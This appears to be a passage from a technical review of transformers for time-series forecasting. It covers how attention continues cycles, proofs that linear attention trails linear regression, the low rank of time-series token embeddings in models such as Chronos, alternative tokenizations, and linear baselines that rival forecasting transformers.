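Some noise can help when a fitted rule has more lags than the signal needs. Clean data then leave the extra weights undetermined, and the fit becomes unstable. *An Efficient Forecasting Approach to Reduce Boundary Effects in Real-Time Time-Frequency Analysis* (2021) shows that a little noise stabilizes the calculation, although more noise makes the forecast worse.

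### How attention continues a cycle

Softmax attention weights are positive and sum to one, but continuing a cycle from its last two readings usually takes weights of opposite sign. The next reading of a sine wave is 2cos(ω) times the latest reading minus the one before it, where ω is the angle the wave advances between readings, and 2cos(ω) is positive whenever a cycle spans more than four readings. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences on a simulated mass on a spring, recorded 25 times a second. They used a single attention head with no feed-forward network and no residual addition.

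At about 7 vibrations per second, the correct weights were −0.44 and −0.98. The attention head produced only positive weights, but a negative output weight flipped both signs, so the model reproduced the motion. With a softer spring, which halved the frequency, the correct weights had opposite signs, and the model failed to reproduce the resonance. Adding a second head that contributed with the opposite sign fixed this.

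Duthé and colleagues then simulated two linked masses that vibrate at two frequencies, and gave the model the position of only one mass. The model failed with three past values and succeeded with four, the number that two frequencies require. Both failures had simple arithmetic causes, and neither an extra head nor an extra past value adds a level of abstraction.

### Patterns that a fixed weighted sum cannot continue

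Consider a heater with one button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on.

| Heater now | Button | Heater next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0 (not pressed) | 0 |
| 0 (off) | 1 (pressed) | 1 |
| 1 (on) | 0 (not pressed) | 1 |
| 1 (on) | 1 (pressed) | 0 |

Suppose a forecaster predicts the last column with a weighted sum of the first two, plus a constant. To fit the first row, the constant must be 0, and to fit the next two, both weights must be 1. The forecast for the last row is then 2, but the right answer is 0. If the four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum predicts 0.5 every time, however much data it has. Adding one product term fixes this. The next state is s + p − 2sp, where s stands for the heater and p for the button.

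This series has patterns at two scales, because a press lasts a moment and the heater may stay on for days. The slow pattern determines whether a press turns the heater on or off, whereas a daily cycle added to a weekly one has the same effect every day. If the data record only the presses, the forecaster has to work out whether the number so far is odd or even. Whether the count is odd or even is a useful intermediate representation, because the forecast depends on it and no weighted sum of the presses gives it.

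Regime switching can hurt a linear forecaster less. Suppose a series follows x_t = 0.9x_{t−1} + noise during some long stretches and x_t = −0.9x_{t−1} + noise during others, and the two regimes are equally common. The best fixed weight on the last reading is zero because the regimes cancel out. But x_t is roughly 0.81x_{t−2} in both regimes, so a weighted sum can use the second-to-last reading. Its mean squared error is 1.81 times the noise variance, compared with 1 times for a forecaster that knows the regime. The regime is also easy to infer from recent readings, because they tend to alternate in sign only in the second regime.

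Another example is a multiplicative cascade, in which each value is a product of factors down a tree. A cascade might start with 8 and multiply it by 1.5 for one half of the period and by 0.5 for the other, which makes 12 and 4. Each half then splits in the same way, and then each quarter, with the larger factor going to a randomly chosen side. One possible result is the series 9, 3, 9, 27, 3, 9, 3, 1. Large values cluster into bursts that contain smaller bursts, as with rainfall.

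The size of the swings in this series depends on the parent's value. A parent of 6 has children 3 and 9, and a parent of 18 has children 9 and 27. An additive rule that got the first three children right would predict 15 for the fourth instead of 27.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, though. The base-3 logarithms of the eight values are 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and this series is the sum of three on-off patterns, one for each level of the tree. If the factors are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the best forecast of the logarithms is linear. A forecaster then needs one nonlinear step at the input to take logarithms and one at the output to undo them, but not a layer for each level of the tree. The argument fails if any value is zero or negative, since it has no logarithm, or if a factor depends on the factors above it.

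The case for stacked representations is strongest when such dependent rules nest. A factory shift may consist of batches, each with a heating phase and a cooling phase. Whether a drop in temperature marks the end of one phase or a fault in another could depend on the phase, the batch and the shift. These hidden states would play the same role as a grammar's hidden symbols, and learning them separately would save data for the same reason.

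Common benchmarks may contain few patterns that need a hierarchy. Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi, in *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, found that accuracy on these benchmarks comes mainly from the dependence of each series on its own past. They attribute their results largely to the benchmarks being self-dependent and stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour does not change over time. The benchmarks could still contain nested rules, since a hidden state also makes a series depend on its own past. But linear forecasters do best on stationary series with strong self-dependence.

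### A proof that linear attention loses to linear regression

In *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied autoregressive data, in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus fresh noise. To keep the mathematics manageable, they analysed linear self-attention, which omits the softmax. The input is a table whose columns are overlapping windows of p + 1 consecutive values. The last column ends in a zero, which the model replaces with its forecast of the next value.

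The case p = 1 shows where attention loses accuracy. The data follow x_{n+1} = ρx_n + noise, and the best forecast is ρx_n. If its parameters are set to the values that are best for very long contexts, the attention layer forecasts

$$\hat{x}_{n+1} = \alpha\,S_n\,x_n, \qquad S_n = \frac{x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_{n-1}x_n}{n}$$

where α is learned and S_n is the average product of neighbouring readings in the context. A linear model uses the same weight every time. The attention layer recomputes its weight from each context, so the weight fluctuates even though the true ρ never changes, and these fluctuations add error.

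Zhou and colleagues proved several results for data of any order p:

- Linear self-attention can't achieve a lower expected error than the best linear predictor.
- At any finite context length n, the best one-layer version is strictly worse.
- For a given process, this gap shrinks no faster than 1/n, so ten times as much context removes at most about nine-tenths of a small gap.
- More layers never increase the lowest achievable error and usually reduce it, but it does not fall below that of linear regression.

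The proof of the strict gap rewrites the attention layer's forecast as a linear regression in which each feature is a recent reading multiplied by an average of products from the context. The size of the gap depends on how much of the last p readings these features cannot reconstruct. Every new reading contains fresh noise, so at finite n the reconstruction is never complete. As n grows, the averages settle to constants, the features become rescaled copies of the last p readings, and the gap closes. The gap and its rate also hold for a wider class of stationary linear processes with symmetric noise.

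The gap can be small. With ρ = 0.5, a series variance of 1 and a context of 100 readings, the forecast above has an excess error of about 0.023, which is about 3 percent of the unavoidable error of 0.75. This is an upper limit on the gap, because better parameters may exist for this context length.

Another theorem covers forecasting many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as if it were data. On autoregressive data, even the best possible predictor's forecasts converge to the mean of the series exponentially fast, and their error rises to the variance of the series. With ρ = 0.9, the best predictor's error reaches half the series variance after about 3.3 steps, because noise gradually wipes out the influence of the last known reading. Attention's error crosses any given threshold no later than the best predictor's, and usually sooner.

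In experiments on synthetic series of 50,000 readings, the attention models followed the data but never beat least-squares regression. Lengthening the context to about 200 readings narrowed the gap but did not close it. Adding layers, from one up to five, reduced the error by less each time, and the error levelled off at that of linear regression.

### What the proof covers

On autoregressive data with known coefficients, no method can forecast better than a weighted sum of the last p readings. The first theorem therefore follows from the choice of data and provides little information about attention. The strict gap and its rate are the more substantial findings.

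Both depend on the simplified architecture. Zhou and colleagues found that a softmax layer did slightly better than the linear version but worse than regression. They left feed-forward networks for later work and suggested that these may contribute much of a transformer's accuracy on time series. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) shows how two softmax attention layers, combined with feed-forward layers, can approximate one linear attention layer. A full transformer can therefore do roughly what linear attention does and may do more, so a lower limit on the error of linear attention is not a lower limit for transformers.

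Residual additions in PatchTST carry each embedded patch through to the final linear map. If the attention and feed-forward outputs were all zero, the forecast would be a weighted sum of the values in the window, plus constants. PatchTST can therefore represent the linear predictor exactly, so if it forecasts autoregressive data less accurately than a linear predictor, the cause must be training, not a limit on what the architecture can represent.

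The collapse theorem also does not apply to perfect cycles, because it assumes that every characteristic root describes a pattern that fades. The roots of the daily and weekly rule all have size 1, so its forecasts repeat forever. Electricity demand probably mixes lasting cycles with disturbances that fade, and only the disturbances should collapse.

Most importantly, the theorems concern one process at a time. Both models learn its coefficients in training, so recalculating the weights for each input can only add noise. In the switching example, recalculating them helps. The average product S_n is positive where readings persist and negative where they alternate, so a single value of α gives the right sign in both regimes. With a long enough stretch of the current regime as context, one layer of linear attention would predict better than any fixed weighted sum.

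Training might not find this solution. In *Curse of Attention*, Ke, Liang and colleagues (2025) analysed how attention learns and concluded that it generalizes poorly when the sign of the next step is inconsistent with the training pattern, although a linear residual network handles this case easily. Zhou and colleagues consider the analysis's synthetic assumptions too restrictive for practical conclusions.

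### A proof that transformers can fit a new series

A forecaster that must handle many different series can't rely on fixed weights, even when every series is a simple cycle. For one clean cycle of unknown length, the missing weight is 2cos(ω) = (x_{t−1} + x_{t−3})/x_{t−2}, which leads to the forecast

$$x_t = \frac{x_{t-1}\,(x_{t-1}+x_{t-3})}{x_{t-2}} - x_{t-2}$$

This is no longer a weighted sum of the readings. The forecaster has to calculate the weight as an intermediate quantity. Attention suits this because it computes new weights for every input.

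*Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can fit an autoregressive model to a series it has never seen, without changing its own parameters. The first layers copy earlier readings so that each position holds its own value and the values before it. This turns the series into examples that each pair some past values with the value that followed. Each later layer improves an estimate of the series' coefficients by taking one step of gradient descent on the squared error over those examples. The last position applies the final estimate to the most recent readings to predict the next one.

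The error falls exponentially with the number of layers, but the proof may require many layers. It requires about 2κ ln(E) layers to reduce the error by a factor of E, where κ measures how hard the regression is. Neighbouring hours of a daily cycle have a correlation of 0.966, which makes κ about 58 for a rule with two lags. The proof then requires more than 500 layers to reduce the error a hundredfold. A trained transformer may need fewer, since it could use a faster method.

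Wu and colleagues showed that Moirai, a forecasting transformer that handles any number of related series at once, can also fit autoregressive models in context. If its pretraining series are only weakly dependent over time, the gap between its test error and the best achievable error shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of pretraining series.

In their experiments, a 12-layer Moirai pretrained on 100 synthetic series improved with longer inputs much as least squares did, even though least squares was given the correct number of lags. The model also worked with numbers of lags and related series that were not in its training data. With ten related series, it needed less data than least squares. Replacing softmax with the simpler function used in the proofs made a negligible difference.

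The signal in these series was weak, however. With five lags and five series, the weights on past readings had a typical size of 0.04. If the related series varied about as much as the noise, the predictable part had only about 4% of the noise variance, and always forecasting zero would have come close to the best score. Matching the error of least squares also doesn't show that the trained model performs gradient descent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they focus mainly on autoregressive data and that their proofs replace softmax with the simpler function.

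These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' theorems. One theorem compares a transformer with a linear model that already has the right coefficients, and the other concerns a transformer that has to find the coefficients itself. Depth helps with the second problem, but differently from how it helps with a grammar. Each layer improves the estimate of the same coefficients, whereas with a grammar the layers identify larger and larger units. The coefficients still count as a useful intermediate representation, since the forecast depends on them and they are hard to read from the raw series.

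Softmax attention can also fit a new series by finding past moments that resemble the present and averaging what followed them, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes. The closest matches get the most weight, and one layer is enough. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) investigated which method trained transformers use on simulated oscillators. It tested whether the intermediate quantities of several known methods were present in the models' hidden vectors and affected the output. The evidence favoured the matrix exponential, which uses a table of coefficients to carry the oscillator's position and velocity forward by one time step, so here too the layers computed the parameters of a linear rule.

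### Building the scales in by hand

Some researchers have built several time scales into the architecture, so the model doesn't need to discover them. Pyraformer, a 2022 transformer, arranges the readings in a pyramid whose upper nodes summarize longer stretches, and restricts attention to nearby nodes. This mainly reduces the computation needed for long windows. TimeMixer (2024) works without attention. It averages the series into several coarser versions, splits each into trend and seasonal parts, and mixes the parts across scales. Zhou and colleagues list it among lighter methods that typically outperform transformers at long forecast lengths, but its simplicity may contribute as much to its success as its use of several scales.

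Averages are weighted sums, which a linear forecaster can already compute, so a coarser version of a series gives it no new information. Built-in scales can reduce computation or bias training towards smoother solutions, but they can't be used to tell whether a button press turns a heater on or off when the same button does both.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Autoregressive Modeling of Time Series Through Functional Narratives*, put the scales into the training task instead. They smooth each series to several degrees, by averaging neighbouring readings or filtering out fast cycles. They then train a transformer to predict each version from all the smoother ones, ending with the original, rather than to predict the next patch in time.

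The theoretical argument uses the wave sin(Mt)/M. As M grows, the wave flattens towards zero, but its slope, cos(Mt), still swings between −1 and 1. A transformer given the raw readings responds smoothly to small changes in its input, so it can't reproduce the slope of such nearly flat waves. Using a suitable sequence of altered versions of the signal avoids the problem. This is a weak reason to expect better forecasts in practice, because noise would hide a wave that small.

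The clearest gains came on artificial data. The researchers pretrained models on fractional Brownian motion, a random process with fluctuations at every scale, and then trained them to estimate three properties of each series. The new method cut error by about 27%, 8% and 24% compared with the best rival for each property, an average of about 20%. The paper reports an average of 26% because it divides by the new method's error instead of the rival's. On sums of sinusoids, where no hierarchy is needed, the average cut was about 3%. Fractional Brownian motion has no hierarchy of rules either, so the larger gain is not evidence that the model found one.

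On 22 real datasets, the method's average error was up to 6% lower than that of the best competing pretraining method. Adding it to PatchTST lowered the average error from 21.78 to 18.33, largely because PatchTST got better at detecting anomalies. Adding it to iTransformer, which treats each whole series as one token, lowered the average error from 16.07 to 15.70. The tasks were classification, filling in missing values and detecting anomalies, so the gains may not carry over to forecasting.

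Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured the error in estimating how strongly a series depends on its past. The full method had an error of 1.27, compared with 1.75 for ordinary next-patch pretraining. Without the rule that each version can use only smoother ones, the error was 1.48. When the model could not connect the versions, it was 1.82. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing several versions of the same signal, and the strict order from coarse to fine added less.

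## How little each time series token carries

The token vectors that enter a transformer's layers are built from very different inputs in text, images and time series. Liang and colleagues compared PatchTST, a time series model, with BERT, a language model, and ViT, an image classifier. BERT's tokens come from a vocabulary of 30,522, and each is represented by a vector of 768 numbers. ViT cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each token starts as 3 × 16 × 16 = 768 numbers and becomes a vector of 768. A PatchTST token starts as 16 readings and becomes a vector of 128. iTransformer, another time series model, turns a whole series of 96 readings into a vector of 512.

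| Model | What one token contains | Length of its vector | Weights in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | one choice from 30,522 | 768 | 23.4 million |
| ViT | 768 pixel values | 768 | 590,000 |
| iTransformer | 96 readings | 512 | 49,000 |
| PatchTST | 16 readings | 128 | 2,048 |

Newer and larger forecasters use even more dimensions per reading. The model card for Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists patches of 32 readings and vectors of 1,280 dimensions, which is 40 dimensions per reading.

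A patch of 16 readings can contain more raw data than a word. Identifying one of 30,522 words takes at most 15 bits, while 16 readings, each recorded to one part in 256, take up 128 bits. A word's advantage is the information the model has stored about it. Every occurrence of "river" uses the same 768 numbers, which training adjusts on every sentence that contains the word. The same 16 readings rarely occur twice, so PatchTST can't store anything about a particular patch and applies the same 2,048 weights to all of them.

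Liang and colleagues add that learning from images partly means compressing the plentiful data in each patch, while a forecaster has to expand a small amount of data into many dimensions. Using fewer dimensions is not an easy fix, because attention compares tokens by dot products and needs room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Liang and colleagues consider it an open question whether time series contain enough distinct meanings to fill those directions.

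### Numerical rank

Multiplying 16 readings by a matrix gives 128-dimensional vectors that can vary in only 16 independent directions. PatchTST's position vectors add more directions, but the position vectors are the same for every series. The vectors may also vary so little along some of the 16 directions that those directions hardly matter. Numerical rank counts only the directions with substantial variation.

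Put the embedded tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix U. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how far the columns, taken together, extend along each. These measurements are the singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. Take two tokens in two dimensions:

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 2, along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and 0.02, along (1, −1). The ordinary rank counts every singular value above zero, so it is 2. The numerical rank counts only those larger than a chosen fraction ε of the largest:

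$$\mathrm{rank}_\varepsilon(U)=\left|\{\,j : \sigma_j(U)/\sigma_1(U)>\varepsilon\,\}\right|$$

Here the second singular value is 0.01 times the first, so the numerical rank is 1 for ε = 0.1 and 2 for ε = 0.001. Replacing U with a matrix of ones, which has rank 1, changes each entry by 0.01. If the two tokens were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, both singular values would equal 1, and dropping either direction would lose a whole token.

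### Measuring the embeddings

Yu and colleagues applied this measure to several pretrained forecasters. Their main example, Amazon's Chronos, uses the architecture of the language model T5. It rescales a series, assigns each reading to one of 4,096 bins, and looks up a learned vector for the bin, as a language model does for a word. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, instead passes patches of 16 readings through a small neural network.

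The researchers used time series forecasting models to embed thousands of patches from signals such as sine waves, exponential curves and white noise. For comparison, they embedded text from *A Tale of Two Cities* with T5, 1,000 small photographs with a ViT, and 1,000 artificial tables with a model built for tabular data. The singular values of the time series embeddings fell much faster than those of the others, so most of the variation in the time series embeddings lay in a few directions.

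Chronos-Bolt's embedding had a lower rank than Chronos's, although each of its tokens holds 16 readings instead of one. Chronos starts training with a random vector for each bin, so neighbouring values begin with unrelated vectors and the model has to learn that they are close. Chronos-Bolt embeds patches with a smooth network, which gives similar patches similar vectors even before training.

### Why smooth embeddings have low rank

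Suppose a token is a single reading x between −1 and 1, and the embedding turns it into d numbers. If each of those numbers were a quadratic function of x, every embedded reading would be a combination of three fixed vectors, one each for 1, x and x². The matrix of embedded readings would then have rank at most 3, even with d = 768.

Yu and colleagues' first theorem extends this to other smooth functions, because polynomials of low degree approximate them well. If each component of the embedding has ν derivatives and the last of these has bounded variation (it doesn't swing up and down without limit), the singular values for L embedded readings satisfy

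$$\sigma_{j+1}=O\!\left(j^{-\nu}\sqrt{dL}\right)$$

For analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point, the bound becomes O(ρ^(−j)√(dL)) for some ρ > 1. If ρ = 2, the bound halves with each extra direction, so ten more directions shrink it about a thousandfold.

This argument is of little use for longer patches, because the number of polynomial terms grows exponentially with the number of readings. The second theorem covers patches of k readings that pass through a small network with a shortcut, Φ(X) = W₃X + W₂ω(W₁X). Each column of X is a patch, and ω is any activation function that never increases the size of a number. For any ε,

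$$\left|\{\,j:\sigma_j(\Phi(X))>\varepsilon\,\lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1X\rVert\,\}\right|\le \min\{d,\;(1+\varepsilon^{-2})\,k\}$$

The proof bounds the sum of the squared singular values. X has k rows, so W₁X has at most k nonzero singular values, and their squares add up to at most k times the square of the largest. The activation function can create new directions, but it can't increase the sum of squares. So at most k/ε² directions can have singular values above ε times the largest singular value of W₁X. The shortcut W₃X adds at most k more directions.

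The limit depends on patch size, not model width, but it is loose. For Chronos-Bolt, with patch size k = 16 and width d = 768, it allows 80 directions at ε = 0.5 and 416 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 it allows 1,616, more than the number of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't limit the number of weaker directions. Experiments give stronger evidence that patch size limits the embedding's rank. When Yu and colleagues pretrained six versions of Chronos-Bolt with different patch sizes, the numerical rank of the embedding rose with patch size.

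### What low-rank tokens mean for attention

The query, key and value matrices of an attention layer have to handle only the vectors that reach them. If those vectors lie close to a space of r dimensions, a researcher can project them onto that space first and ignore how the matrices treat every other direction. Yu and colleagues proved that this works for every input series at once. Let Ξ be the matrix of all embedded vectors that can occur. Under mild limits on the size of the weights, query, key and value matrices of rank r reproduce the layer's output with an error of

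$$O\!\left(\sqrt{d}\;\sigma_{r+1}(\Xi)\right)$$

They also constructed high-rank inputs for which any value matrix of rank r gives an error of at least σ_{r+1}/4. This is a worst case, so it shows only that text can require large attention matrices.

The theorem shows that small-rank matrices are enough, but training might still produce large-rank ones. To test this, the researchers compared Chronos and T5 models of matching sizes that differed only in their pretraining data. The rank of T5's query matrices grew almost in proportion to model width, while the rank of Chronos's stayed low. Chronos begins training with very small weights, and training enlarges them only in some directions, which may explain the low rank.

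A further experiment tested the cause directly by pretraining Chronos models with fixed embeddings of chosen ranks, from 1 to 32. Embeddings of higher rank led to attention matrices of higher rank. The number of heads also had an effect. With the width fixed at 1,024, models with more heads had query matrices of higher rank, because each head picked out its own set of directions.

### The flow of ranks

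The low rank applies to the first layer's input. The rank rises in deeper layers, which Yu and colleagues call the flow of ranks. Suppose a layer has 12 heads and its input has rank 16. Each head's output has rank at most 16, so the concatenated outputs have rank at most 192. The residual connection adds the input back, which raises the limit to 208. Yu and colleagues proved a version of this for numerical rank. With h heads, the kth singular value of a layer's output is at most roughly the input's singular value at position k/(h + 1), times a factor proportional to h. This bound covers only attention, and the feed-forward networks can raise the rank further.

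In Chronos, the rank of the query matrices increased from layer to layer. Yu and colleagues found the same trend in Moirai, VisionTS (which forecasts with an image model) and WaveToken (which uses a different kind of token). In T5, the increase was visible only with a large ε, because its word vectors already filled most of the available directions.

This growth could mean that the layers are building a representation. Yu and colleagues compare it to a technique from physics, the Koopman operator, which adds dimensions to a complicated system until its behaviour becomes approximately linear. This can help with the heater with a single button, for example. Once a layer adds the product of state and button press as a third dimension, the heater's next state is a weighted sum of the three.

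Rank can also grow without any such gain. When Chronos was given a series of zeros, which has no pattern to represent, the singular values of each layer's input still spread out with depth. In a separate simulation, attention layers with random weights also raised the rank of their input, and more heads raised it further. A higher rank therefore shows that the vectors occupy more directions, but not that a probe could read anything useful from them.

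Some evidence suggests that forecasts depend on the extra directions. Yu and colleagues pretrained versions of Moirai with attention matrices at a quarter of their usual size. They measured errors in the predicted range of outcomes with weighted quantile loss (WQL), and compared forecast errors with those of a naive rule using mean absolute scaled error (MASE). When every layer had the same rank, WQL was 6.9% higher than in the full model and MASE was 5.0% higher. When the rank grew with depth, they were only 0.1% and 1.4% higher. Later layers therefore seem to need more directions than early ones, though these results don't show what the directions hold.

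### Compressing Chronos

If a forecaster's attention matrices use few directions, removing the rest should do little harm. Yu and colleagues tested this by deleting the weak directions from the attention matrices of pretrained forecasters, without retraining, and did the same to the language model T5. In the table, each error is divided by the original model's error, so 1 means no change. Overlap compares the lists of the ten most likely next tokens before and after the deletion. It is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

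| Attention size kept | Chronos WQL on new datasets | Chronos overlap | T5 log-perplexity | T5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | 1.027 | 0.999 | 1.085 | 0.871 |
| 56.9% | 0.945 | 0.997 | 1.290 | 0.730 |
| 39.3% | 0.990 | 0.979 | 1.544 | 0.568 |
| 23.7% | 1.030 | 0.883 | 1.652 | 0.345 |
| 15.1% | 1.566 | 0.717 | 2.530 | 0.301 |
| 7.3% | 3.562 | 0.308 | 3.313 | 0.227 |

With its attention reduced to 23.7% of its original size, Chronos's errors rose by between 0.5% and 5.3%, depending on the score and the datasets. T5 got worse at every step of the reduction, and at 23.7% its log-perplexity was 65% higher, which would turn a perplexity of 10 into about 45. Chronos also broke down once less than about a fifth of its attention size remained.

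Part of this contrast may come from the tasks. Chronos's bins are in order, so a slightly damaged model that picks a neighbouring bin makes only a small error. T5's vocabulary has no such order, so the next token can be an unrelated word. But this can't explain why Chronos's weight matrices had lower ranks than T5's.

Training a small model from the start worked better than shrinking a finished one. Yu and colleagues increased the rank with depth, setting it to d₀(1 + i)^α, rounded up, for layer i. The smallest version, with d₀ = 3 and α = 0.27, has rank 4 in layer 1 and rank 6 in layer 12, compared with 64 in the uncompressed model. Its attention matrices were 7.5% of the original size, yet its errors were between 3.4% lower and 3.4% higher than the original's. It forecast in 65% less time and used 81% less memory. The savings were smaller for a Chronos-Bolt model that was already small.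 Its most compressed version took 48% less time and used 20% less memory, with errors within about 1% of the original's.

These results concern attention. In both Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, the feed-forward matrices were generally harder to compress than the attention matrices.

### What low rank leaves open

Yu and colleagues stress that low rank comes from the embedding and doesn't mean the series is simple. Patches of 16 white-noise readings are about as unpredictable as patches can be, but a linear embedding still places them in a space of at most 16 dimensions. A simple series can have an even lower rank. Patches from the earlier example of a daily cycle plus a weekly one span only four dimensions, because a sine and a cosine for each cycle are enough to describe them all. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that embedded noise generally had a higher rank than an embedded sine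 wave.

Low rank also doesn't rule out a hierarchy in the series. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' artificial grammar had a vocabulary of four symbols, so its embedded tokens had a rank of at most four, apart from position. Their transformers still learned every level of the tree. A novel written in binary would need only two token vectors and would keep all of its grammar. In such cases the meaning is in the order of the tokens, and the layers have to assemble it. Small tokens don't make this impossible, but they add work, since the model must first combine many of them into a unit that a language model receives ready-made.

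Larger patches, or tokens that combine many variables, would raise the rank. Yu and colleagues analysed series of a single variable and note that their results may not apply when there are many. If one token held 16 hours of data from each of 862 traffic sensors, it would contain 13,792 numbers, far more than an image patch. But recent forecasters for many variables mostly keep tokens small. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes a model that uses patches and a separate kind of attention to exchange information between related series. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* describes a model that also builds each token from a single patch, except for inputs whose future values are known, such as holidays, where it joins the current patch to later ones.

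### Tokens that carry more

Changing only how patches are mapped to vectors does little to improve forecasts, though better tokens should help if the problem is that each token carries too little information. Liang and colleagues replaced PatchTST's linear embedding with a convolution, a small network and a residual block, and the model's error on weather data stayed between 0.153 and 0.158. Freezing the linear embedding at its random starting values also made no difference.

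Chronos's bins make the input resemble text, but each token still holds one reading. In *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 600 million parameters on series binned in different ways. With the standard recipe, which divides each series by its average size and uses evenly spaced bins, forecast error (MASE) was 2.47 with 4,096 bins and 4.87 with 512. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation before binning gave 2.59 with 4,096 bins and 2.34 with 512. A well-designed small vocabulary thus did slightly better than a large one, whereas the researchers note that language models tend to benefit from larger vocabularies. Extra bins make a reading more precise, but they don't add meaning the way a new word does.

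Moving from single readings to patches brings a larger gain. In *Byte Pair Encoding for Efficient Time Series Forecasting*, Götz, Kollovieh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Chronos that read patches of four or eight values. The best version with eight-value patches had a lower error than the best original Chronos on all seven test datasets, although on weather data the difference was only 0.001. The training objective also changed, so patching may not account for the whole improvement. Patches remain the usual choice in large pretrained forecasters. *Zeus* (2026) attributes this partly to the need to accept inputs of any length, which many alternatives can't easily do.

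Götz and colleagues propose time series tokens that are closer to words. Their method sorts the readings into bins, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, as byte pair encoding does with the letters of a text. It stops when new tokens become too rare for a model to learn. Long tokens form where the data are regular. With a vocabulary of 1,675, a token covered 23 readings on average in the weather data and about three in the traffic data.

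One direction in the learned vectors for these tokens corresponded to a pattern's average and another to its spread. Among patterns with a large spread, the vectors also distinguished straight trends from curved ones. These features are closer to summary statistics than to the meanings of words.

The new vocabulary cut the error by about 40% compared with the original Chronos, but on its own it did worse than the best patch version on four of the seven datasets. Götz and colleagues then added a correction to the output step that lets a bin stand for slightly different values depending on the bin before it. With the correction, the method did better than patches on five datasets. They put its average advantage over patches at 12.7%, but by their figures it reduced error by about 7% compared with the best patch version on each dataset. Much of the advantage thus depends on the correction rather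 than the vocabulary.

Other researchers have built tokens from frequencies. Cutting a series into patches blurs its cycles, and a patch of 16 hours can't contain a whole day. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits the frequencies of the whole input window into bands, shifts each band down to low frequencies, and samples it at regular intervals. With these tokens, PatchTST's average error fell by 6%, 8% and 17% on three standard benchmarks of electricity transformer temperatures. Each token draws on the entire window. For a window of 320 readings and a sampling interval of 16, it would contain 340 numbers instead of 16, so the gain may come as much from the extra numbers in each token as from the treatment of frequencies.

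Wavelets separate a series into coarse and fine parts while keeping track of when things happen. In the simplest version, the readings 5, 7, 6 and 2 become the pair averages 6 and 4 and the half-differences −1 and 2, from which the original readings can be recovered. *Enhancing Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting via Wavelet-based Tokenization* (Masserano, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) introduced WaveToken, which uses a smoother version. It sorts the resulting numbers into 1,024 bins and trains a T5 model to predict the coarse part of the future before the fine part. On datasets not in its training data, WaveToken beat Chronos models of the same size in 83% of comparisons, with a quarter of the vocabulary. It is slower than patch-based models because it generates one number at a time.

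Splitting the averages repeatedly would build a hierarchy of increasingly coarse time scales into the input. Masserano and colleagues tested several levels of splitting on a small version of the model and found that one split was enough. They suggest that more levels made it harder for attention to find the relevant numbers.

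## Experiments that remove or replace parts of forecasting transformers

Even if each token carries little information, a transformer's layers could still combine the tokens into something useful. Researchers test this by removing parts of a forecasting transformer and measuring how much less accurate its forecasts become. The first influential test of this kind replaced the whole transformer with a single matrix.

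### The linear baselines of 2022

The early forecasting transformers had beaten their competitors at predicting hundreds of steps ahead. But those competitors predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in as input, so their errors accumulated, whereas most of the transformers produced all the future values at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this difference explained most of the gains. They built the simplest model that also predicts everything at once:

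$$\hat{x} = Wx$$

Here x holds the past readings and x̂ the forecast. With a window of 336 readings and a forecast of 96, W has 32,256 weights, and the model uses the same weights for every series in a dataset. DLinear, the best-known variant, splits the window into a moving average over 25 readings and a remainder, multiplies each part by its own matrix, and adds the results. Another variant, NLinear, subtracts the last reading first and adds it back at the end. Both forecasts are weighted sums of the past readings, so the single matrix can represent anything that either variant can.

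The comparison covered five transformers and nine datasets. Four of the datasets, known as ETT, came from electrical power equipment, and others contained the electricity use of 321 customers, readings from 862 road sensors around San Francisco and the exchange rates of eight countries. In most cases, the best linear model's error was 20% to 50% lower than that of FEDformer, the strongest transformer. The table gives the MSE for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

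| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Repeating the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.865 | 1.295 |

On exchange rates, repeating the last reading did as well as DLinear and beat every transformer. On ETTh1, FEDformer and DLinear were level.

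Zeng and colleagues then simplified Informer in stages. They replaced each attention layer with a linear layer, then removed the feed-forward networks and other components, and finally kept only one matrix. On ETTh1, the error 96 hours ahead fell from 0.865 to 0.613, then 0.454, then 0.400. The single matrix had the lowest error in all eight combinations of dataset and forecast length, but not every stage reduced the error. On exchange rates 96 days ahead, replacing attention raised it from 0.847 to 1.003, and most of the improvement came from the next stage. So Informer as a whole suited these data badly, but the experiment doesn't isolate attention as the cause.

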